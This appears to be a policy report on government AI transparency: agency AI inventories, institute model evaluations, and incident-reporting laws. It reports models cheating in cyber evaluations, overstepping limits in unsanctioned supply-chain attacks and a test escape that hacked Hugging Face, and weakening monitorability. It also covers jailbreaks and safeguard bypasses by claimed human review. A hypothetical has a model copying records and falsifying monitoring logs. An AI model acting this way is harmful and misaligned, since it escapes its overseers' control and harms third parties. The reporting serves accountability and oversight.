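Hiring may follow the same pattern. ICE classed an AI tool that scored job applicants' résumés as high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably is not high-impact, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports.

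### Late, missing and empty entries

Mobile Fortify is a phone app with which immigration agents compare a person's face or fingerprints with government records. Agents began using it in May 2025, and the news site 404 Media revealed it that June from leaked emails. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, objected in a coalition letter that privacy officers had found a privacy impact assessment necessary but decided that existing paperwork was sufficient. The app first appeared in Homeland Security's inventory in January 2026, with this information about ICE's use:

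| Field | Entry in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| In use since | May 2025 |
| High-impact | Yes |
| AI impact assessment | Unfinished |
| Potential impacts | Not yet identified |
| Monitoring for harm to privacy and civil liberties | Still in development |
| Fail-safe against significant harm | Not established |
| Appeal process | Not established |

This disclosure came too late for anyone the app had misidentified in the first eight months. It was still useful because it put on the official record that agents were using a high-impact tool whose results people had no established way to appeal.

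The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, more than five years after the executive order. Its officials could not explain why it had not published one earlier, citing missing documents and staff turnover, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not posted updates when FedScoop checked after the April 2026 deadline. Brookings notes that the inventories also leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme.

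FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the department's July update with the January version. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and had deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. ICE had moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", which exempts it from most of the rules, although the department had reported it as operational since September 2025. The update also showed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although the January inventory listed it as not yet deployed.

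The department had improved some entries. It reclassified an airport-screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, and its new entry for the translation tool named the vendor, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them. It also disclosed that ICE had retired "Hurricane Score", a system in use since 2019 that scored immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond.

Many entries contain too little information to be useful. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on safeguards, counting "in progress" as missing. That share may now be lower, because Veterans Affairs, which reports more high-impact uses than any other agency, filled in all nine fields for its 90 deployed ones in an April update. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found an FBI tool whose output the Justice Department described only as "text".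 An agency may have put a safeguard in place without reporting it, so someone trying to contest a decision can't tell from a blank field whether the safeguard exists.

### Britain: a mandate and a slow start

In Britain's register, public bodies explain how and why they use algorithmic tools, following a common template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The standard was voluntary from early 2022. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), published that December, sets out the detailed rules.

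*Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in Government, 2025) reports that there were 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. About two years of voluntary reporting had therefore produced roughly six. The mandate helped, but Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to adopt the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting does not mean teams will immediately submit their records. Her team still had to work through the departments to get them.

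The government then promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025. It considers the promise kept. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* counts 136 records from 73 public bodies. However, the departments drew up the list of tools themselves, and the promise did not cover their associated public bodies, so tools could be missing from the register even if the promise was kept.

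The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows departments to withhold information where publication might endanger health and safety, prejudice law enforcement, harm commercial interests or help people to game a process. The last of these grounds could easily apply to a model that selects benefit claims for investigation, which is the kind of tool claimants would want to know about.

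Australia has a looser requirement. Since February 2025, its agencies have had to publish a statement on how they use AI. A year later, researchers led from the University of Sydney found that many of the statements were hard to find or gave little information (ADM+S, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

### Canada: a published risk score

Canada gives officials less discretion over what counts as high-impact. Under a 2019 federal directive, a department that wants to automate all or part of an administrative decision about people must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire on topics such as the decision, the data and the people affected. The score from the answers places the system on one of four levels. Higher levels carry stricter requirements, such as more independent review and more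 human involvement in decisions.

The scoring rules are public. A system that scores up to 25% of the possible risk points is Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything above that Level IV. A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. For example, a tool for sorting benefit claims that scores 55% would be Level III, but enough safeguards would bring its score below 50% and move it to Level II, where the duties are lighter.

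The department still answers the questions about its own system, so it can still give answers that are too favorable. But an outsider can see which answers produced the level and dispute each one, whereas an American downgrade may come with no explanation. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* also praises the directive for requiring consultation with some stakeholders from the start of a project, but recommends adding a public comment period and a duty to respond to the comments. In 2025 Canada also launched a general register of AI uses, similar to the American inventory.

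### The European Union: a database with a closed section

The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, which include many used to decide on benefits, school places and jobs. Providers must register a system before they put it on the market, and public authorities must register their use of it. Anyone can search most of the database.

Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can open. Entries there still omit the description of the system's data and logic, and the summary of the public authority's assessment of effects on fundamental rights. The usual reason for such secrecy, that suspects and smugglers could use the details to avoid detection, may justify hiding how a system works but hardly justifies hiding that it exists. The United States has published the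 name and start date of the Mobile Fortify app and which safeguards it lacked. If a European border force used a similar app, the public would not find it in the database.

The Act also lets providers decide that a system in a listed area is not high-risk if it only does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that decision and still register the system, so the public can see who has claimed the exemption. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish this registration duty as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify EU technology law. Parliament and the member states kept the duty but reduced the information providers must give, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains.

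The omnibus delayed the register more than it shrank it. It was published as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The requirements for high-risk systems had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the trade association Leaseurope, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. Registration depends on a system counting as high-risk under those rules, so before the end of 2027 the database will probably include few of the systems used to assess Europeans' benefit claims.

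## How government institutes published model evaluations from 2023

Public registers cover AI that agencies run themselves. Since late 2023, government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested private companies' frontier models, often before release. The companies provide their models voluntarily, and the institutes have published only a small part of their results.

### Two institutes and their first agreements

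The British government launched the AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind, in November 2023. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025, as UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* notes.

The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute (US AISI) after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), Lutnick described the change as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security".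 In 2026 CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* promises to publish "a select portion" of results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. The institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. Its first results, published in May 2024, covered five models identified only as red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers did not know whether the institute had tested the developers' latest versions. Anonymous results like these can inform debate about what AI can do in general, but they cannot help anyone choose between products.

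In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. That August, CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, CAISI would receive major new models before and after their release and suggest safety improvements to the companies. The announcement did not mention publishing test results.

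### The joint reports of late 2024

US AISI and UK AISI nevertheless published two detailed joint reports in 2024. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) came out on 19 November, and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) on 18 December. Each included a short summary and a long technical report. The institutes ran separate tests and compared each model with earlier ones from both companies.

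| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level hacking challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

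The third row gives the average improvement, on a scale where 100% is the best that humans have achieved. The other rows give the share of tasks solved.

The o1 summary and the technical report give different figures for the apprentice-level challenges. The summary gives o1 a score of 36%, ten points below the best comparison model, but the technical report gives both models 46%. Someone who read only the summary would think o1 had done worse than an earlier model on these British challenges, even though it beat every earlier model on the American ones. Readers can spot this kind of slip because the institutes published both documents.

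The institutes reported plainly that jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's attempts with publicly available jailbreaks succeeded in most cases, and UK AISI found that it could routinely get past the safeguards. The o1 report had no section on safeguards.

UK AISI withheld its biology findings on both models, while CAISI published its own. CAISI gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions from a public set on practical laboratory research (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The model did worse than human experts in most categories, but beat them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. UK AISI may have withheld its findings because its tests were more sensitive, but the reports give no reason.

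Both reports called their findings preliminary, gave no verdict on release, and warned readers not to take the results as a sign that a model was safe or appropriate to release. The testers had limited time and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so users would probably get more out of the models than the testers did. The version of o1 they received also lacked some of its final safeguards and had trouble using software tools, according to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

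Anthropic and OpenAI saw the initial findings before releasing their models. The public saw them 28 days after the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 days after that of o1. OpenAI mentioned the two institutes' testing in the o1 system card, the developer's own account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards, but did not include their results.

### Inside the DeepSeek V4 Pro report

Later CAISI reports were shorter, but some still contained enough detail for readers to examine the method. CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 1 May 2026. V4 Pro is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, so CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation. CAISI ran the model on cloud computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

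CAISI used nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It compared V4 Pro with three American models. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
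| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | No score | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The overall score comes from a method based on item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sit tests of varying difficulty. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model therefore has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight.

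On the scale CAISI used, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds were more than 12 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. V4 Pro matched models only two months old by DeepSeek's own figures. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. V4 Pro was close to the American models in science and mathematics, but well behind the best of them on hacking, PortBench and the abstract puzzles.

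CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which is a good answer to any suspicion that it picked them to make DeepSeek look bad. Using private tasks was also sensible, since a developer cannot easily train a model on unpublished questions. But outsiders cannot rerun two of the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst, because the tasks in PortBench and the semi-private puzzle set are not public.

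Another weakness, disclosed in the notes to the results table, is that CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only a subset of the tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond. This was the only hacking benchmark, so a fifth of the overall score depends on that estimate. CAISI also capped how much computation a model could use on several of the tests. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising such caps changes both a model's measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve. CAISI promised to publish a fuller account of its method later.

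The V4 Pro report covers only capability and cost. CAISI's previous DeepSeek evaluation, published in September 2025, also tested security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

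### More than 40 evaluations, four reports

Four days after the V4 Pro report, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST's news list for CAISI shows four reports on named models up to that date.

| Published | Models evaluated | Developer | Tested before release? |
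|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic (US) | Yes |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI (US) | Yes |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek (China) | No |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | No |

CAISI may have posted other results elsewhere, but a few more would still leave most of the 40 evaluations unpublished. The published share could also be smaller than one in ten. NIST gave the total while describing evaluations under its agreements with developers, and it has not named DeepSeek as one of those developers. If the total covers only work under those agreements, the public has seen at most two reports out of 40, or one in twenty. NIST did not explain what it counts as one evaluation, so several tests of the same model may count separately.

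The reports are split equally between American and Chinese developers' models, and all those on American models came first. From January 2025 to early May 2026, the list includes two reports devoted to DeepSeek models and none devoted to an American model. The three model evaluations NIST has listed since then are also of Chinese models.

The DeepSeek reports include seven American models as comparisons, among them gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The table above shows that GPT-5.5, a leading American model, solved 71% of the hacking tasks. The 2024 reports gave much more information, because they described how testers had probed a particular model before release and what had gone wrong.

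Some findings on American models reached the public through the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025) announced that CAISI and UK AISI had found security problems in the two companies' systems, and referred readers to the companies' blogs for details. SecureWorld reports that testers in CAISI's work with Anthropic could get past safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic fixed the flaws. This was a reasonable way to publish repaired flaws, but it left the company to describe its own weaknesses.

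### The agreements of May 2026

The announcement that gave the total of 40 also introduced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

Under the agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release. NIST says developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can see what the model can do when it does not refuse. Experts from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. NIST lists the benefits as information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding "in government" of what AI can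 do. As in 2024, the announcement did not mention publication.

The centre's current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, though unclassified results can still go unpublished.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said in Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* that CAISI was the right body to do such work. SecureWorld was more sceptical, noting that CAISI had no permanent legal standing and had lost a director, Collin Burns, after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. It argued that CAISI's credibility would depend on whether its assessments changed what companies released. Outsiders can hardly judge that without seeing the findings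 or the changes.

The public may not know that the testing took place. Nextgov/FCW wrote that CAISI had examined DeepSeek "prior to evaluating U.S.-based AI models", although CAISI had been testing American models since 2024. A month after the agreements, Executive Order 14409 set up a further, partly classified review of frontier models.

### Why Chinese models got the reports

CAISI may simply have been following instructions when it published its September 2025 evaluation. NIST describes the evaluation as a response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to research frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. CAISI's job also includes assessing American systems, but NIST does not mention a similar instruction to publish those results.

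Access may also affect what CAISI publishes. It can download a Chinese open-weight model and publish what it likes, but it can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees to provide it. A developer might want to review a report first or keep trade secrets out of it, and CAISI has reason to avoid upsetting a company whose next model it hopes to test. The agreements may include terms on review or confidentiality, but NIST's announcements do not describe any. The 2024 agreements evidently allowed publication, since the reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed within four months. Any bar on publishing must therefore come from the renegotiated terms or from a later decision by officials or companies.

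Institutes withhold some findings for security reasons, since a method for removing a model's safeguards or a description of an unfixed flaw could help an attacker. But the V4 Pro report includes a hacking score for a model that anyone can download, and the score gives no instructions for an attack. CAISI could publish the same kind of score for an American model after release, as it already does when it includes one for comparison.

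The reports also had political uses. In the September 2025 announcement, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements may still be accurate, but an administration that wants to promote American AI has less reason to publish the flaws its testers find in American models.

### What UK AISI publishes and withholds

UK AISI also depends on the companies' goodwill but has published more about American models, which makes it harder to blame voluntary access alone. It was slow to start publishing. By December 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 models and shared the results mainly with officials and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The titles and summaries on the institute's list of posts name only five American models it had tested by then: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1,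 and three Claude models checked for misaligned behaviour, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5.

On 18 December 2025 it published the Frontier AI Trends Report, which the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes as its first public overview of how the most advanced systems are developing. The report draws on two years of tests in areas such as cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and safeguards. Such an overview is good for following trends but less useful for answering questions about one product.

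In 2026 the institute named models more often. In the spring it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had improved significantly on multi-step simulations of cyberattacks, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models. These posts are closer to the 2024 joint reports than anything on NIST's list from the same period is, because each focuses on a named American model.

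UK AISI also tested Chinese models, and found in July 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for V4 Pro covered five fields, so the two results don't contradict each other. UK AISI's figure is more useful to readers worried about cyberattacks, who have it only because a second government published its results.

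The institute has been fairly open about its tools and their faults. It released its testing software, Inspect, in April 2024, and CAISI used part of it to evaluate V4 Pro. In July 2026 the institute disclosed that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which outside researchers need to know before trusting any score, including the institute's own.

UK AISI's most recent major publication, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), examines whether people will be able to supervise AI agents. It defines a model as monitorable if others can catch it when it does something undesirable. One common method is to have a second AI model read the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and block harmful steps. UK AISI had warned in May 2026 that such oversight could erode. It then used its pre-deployment tests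 to track the properties that make monitoring possible, and reported on 2 December that many were weakening, some faster than it had expected. The accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, adds that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read.

This finding is a strong example of why publication is useful. It matters to every company that deploys agents, and it comes from unreleased models that outside researchers could not have tested. Readers also learn of a problem with the companies' methods of control without learning how to exploit it.

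UK AISI still decides for itself what to publish. Its policy lets it withhold details of its methods and any proprietary, sensitive or national-security material. It is part of a government department that also wants good relations with AI companies. When it published its 2024 reports, the institute stated that it was withholding biology findings, but it has given no similar notice for most of the 30 or more models it had tested by the end of 2025.

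The companies also have some control, because they can refuse to provide a model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that UK AISI would not get access to new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Avoiding unwelcome publicity and concern about security are both possible motives. The institute had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident in its own testing, and did not announce that most testing could resume until the start of October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026).

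## Incident-reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union

Companies can choose whether to let the British and American institutes test their models, but California and the European Union already require developers of the most capable models to report certain serious incidents to officials. New York will do the same from January 2027. The public does not see these reports and gets a yearly summary at most.

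### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The threshold is based on computation, not ability, so it excludes very capable models that took less computation. Frontier developers may report incidents with such models but do not have to. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update these definitions.

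A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model behaves), or changes or copies them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
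- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, causing death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

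Deception is the only kind of incident that developers must report before anyone is harmed. If someone stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would have to tell the state only if the theft led to harm. The act's whistleblower chapter defines "incident" more broadly, so that a theft of weights also counts if it causes property damage or loss.

The developer must report the incident to the emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police or another public safety agency, within 24 hours. A report to the emergency office needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally at the time. Developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially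 through a portal linked from Cal OES's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

### What Californians can read

SB 53 exempts these reports as a class from the California Public Records Act, the state's counterpart to FOIA, so nobody can obtain them through a records request. Unlike a federal agency under FOIA, the California office does not have to release even the harmless parts, such as the date of an incident. The state constitution required the Legislature to justify this limit, and the Legislature's stated reason is that the reports "may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response".

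From 1 January 2027, the office must instead produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since the last report. The report goes to the Legislature and the governor. SB 53 does not require the office to post it online, but reports to the Legislature are normally public. The office must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. From the same date, the attorney general must produce a similar yearly report on warnings from employees who work on safety risks, whom the act protects from retaliation.

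Large developers also send the emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Since companies can use a new model internally before releasing it, these summaries may be the earliest warning any state official gets. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are exempt from records requests, and the yearly report covers only incidents, so the public will not learn even how many summaries the office received.

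The information that the public can read promptly comes from the companies. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. This report can be part of a system card. The developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

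Readers therefore learn that something is missing and roughly what it is, but the act has no procedure for contesting a redaction. Only the attorney general can sue a large developer for publishing an inadequate document or failing to report an incident, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that the legislature pass agreed changes. She signed those changes on 27 March 2026. They brought the act, including some key definitions, closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

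A company that already complies with California's SB 53 will recognize much of New York's amended RAISE Act. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. Both laws require the same four items in an incident report and also let members of the public file one.

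The deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes it as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. It says the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. If so, a company could spend three weeks working out what happened and still report on time.

In New York, reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the original bill would have sent them to the attorney general. The new office will also enforce parts of the act against large developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk, so companies will report incidents to a body that can penalize them. Aviation officials avoided this by having NASA receive pilots' reports.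 California formally separates reporting from enforcement, but its emergency office may pass reports to other state agencies.

Fisher Phillips lists annual publications among the office's duties. The act takes effect in 2027, so an annual report covering a full year of incidents cannot appear before 2028. Anyone who wants more detail would have to request it under the state's Freedom of Information Law, which lets agencies withhold trade secrets and records whose release could endanger a person's life or safety.

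### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act requires incident reports for two kinds of AI. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a benefit or a job. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so the European rule covers more models.

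The Act defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is a wider list than California's. A hiring tool that unlawfully discriminated against applicants would qualify, though it injured nobody.

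Under Article 73, the system's provider, usually the company that developed it, reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The provider has 15 days after learning of the incident, ten if someone has died, and two if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. Because the digital omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, Article 73 will cover few incidents, if any, before 2 December 2027.

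Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the omnibus did not postpone it. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and to national authorities where appropriate. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that do not comply.

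The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that sets out how providers can meet these duties. It replaces "undue delay" with fixed deadlines. A company that has signed it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The report should explain the chain of events and the root cause, and mention related patterns, including near misses, whereas California requires only a short and plain statement. A company that has not signed the code must still report, but has no fixed deadline.

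Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, in order to protect trade secrets, investigations, and public and national security, among other things. The article is less absolute than California's exemption because people in the EU can still ask the Commission for a document under its general access rules. The Commission must give a reason if it refuses, such as commercial interests or a continuing investigation. But neither the Commission nor the national authorities have to publish incident reports, or even an annual count of them.

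Companies that have signed the Code publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from an AI governance research organisation, says that the EU does not require independent investigations of incidents or require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry.

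### One incident under each law

Suppose that in March 2027 a Californian company runs new tests on a frontier model that it already sells in the United States and Europe. While working on a programming task inside a closed test network, the model finds a gap, reaches a server belonging to a Dutch parts supplier, and copies 40,000 customer records. Engineers notice on 5 March, delete the copies and close the gap, and nobody is hurt.

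In California, the company would check the incident against the four kinds of critical safety incident. No one touched the model's weights. The developer lost control of the model, but this injured nobody. An unsupervised cyberattack can be a catastrophic risk, and data can count as property because the act includes intangible property, but the loss is nowhere near $1 billion. The remaining kind is deception by the model. If the model used access that had been left open and deceived no one, the company owes the state no report, and Californians don't learn about the incident from their government.

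If the model had also falsified the logs that its developer used to monitor it, a report might be due by 20 March. The developer would first have to judge for itself whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The incident could then appear in a public, anonymous total from January 2028, about ten months later.

New York would probably treat the case the same way, because its definitions closely follow California's. If the model had deceived its developer, the company would have three days to report the incident after deciding that it qualified, and the public would have to wait for the office's annual report.

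The company would most likely have to report in the EU. Article 73 would not apply, because the model is not a high-risk system and the rules for such systems will not have started. Under the Code of Practice, a cyberattack by the model is reportable within five days if it caused a serious cybersecurity breach, so the AI Office should receive a report by 10 March. Copying personal data may also breach data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The duty to report would be less certain if the company had not yet released the model, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. The AI Office would not have to tell anyone outside government about a report it received.

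The people whose records the model copied might learn of the breach sooner through EU data protection law. The Dutch supplier must notify the national data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell its customers if the risk to them is high, though the notice need not mention that the intruder was an AI model. These duties apply only once the supplier knows about the breach, and SB 53 does not require the developer to inform the supplier.

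So the EU would probably receive a report but not have to publish it, while California, which must publish something, would receive no report.

### California reconsiders its threshold

A similar incident had already happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI. However, the office of California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met SB 53's threshold, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). If the threshold is that unclear, companies have plenty of room for interpretation when deciding whether to report.

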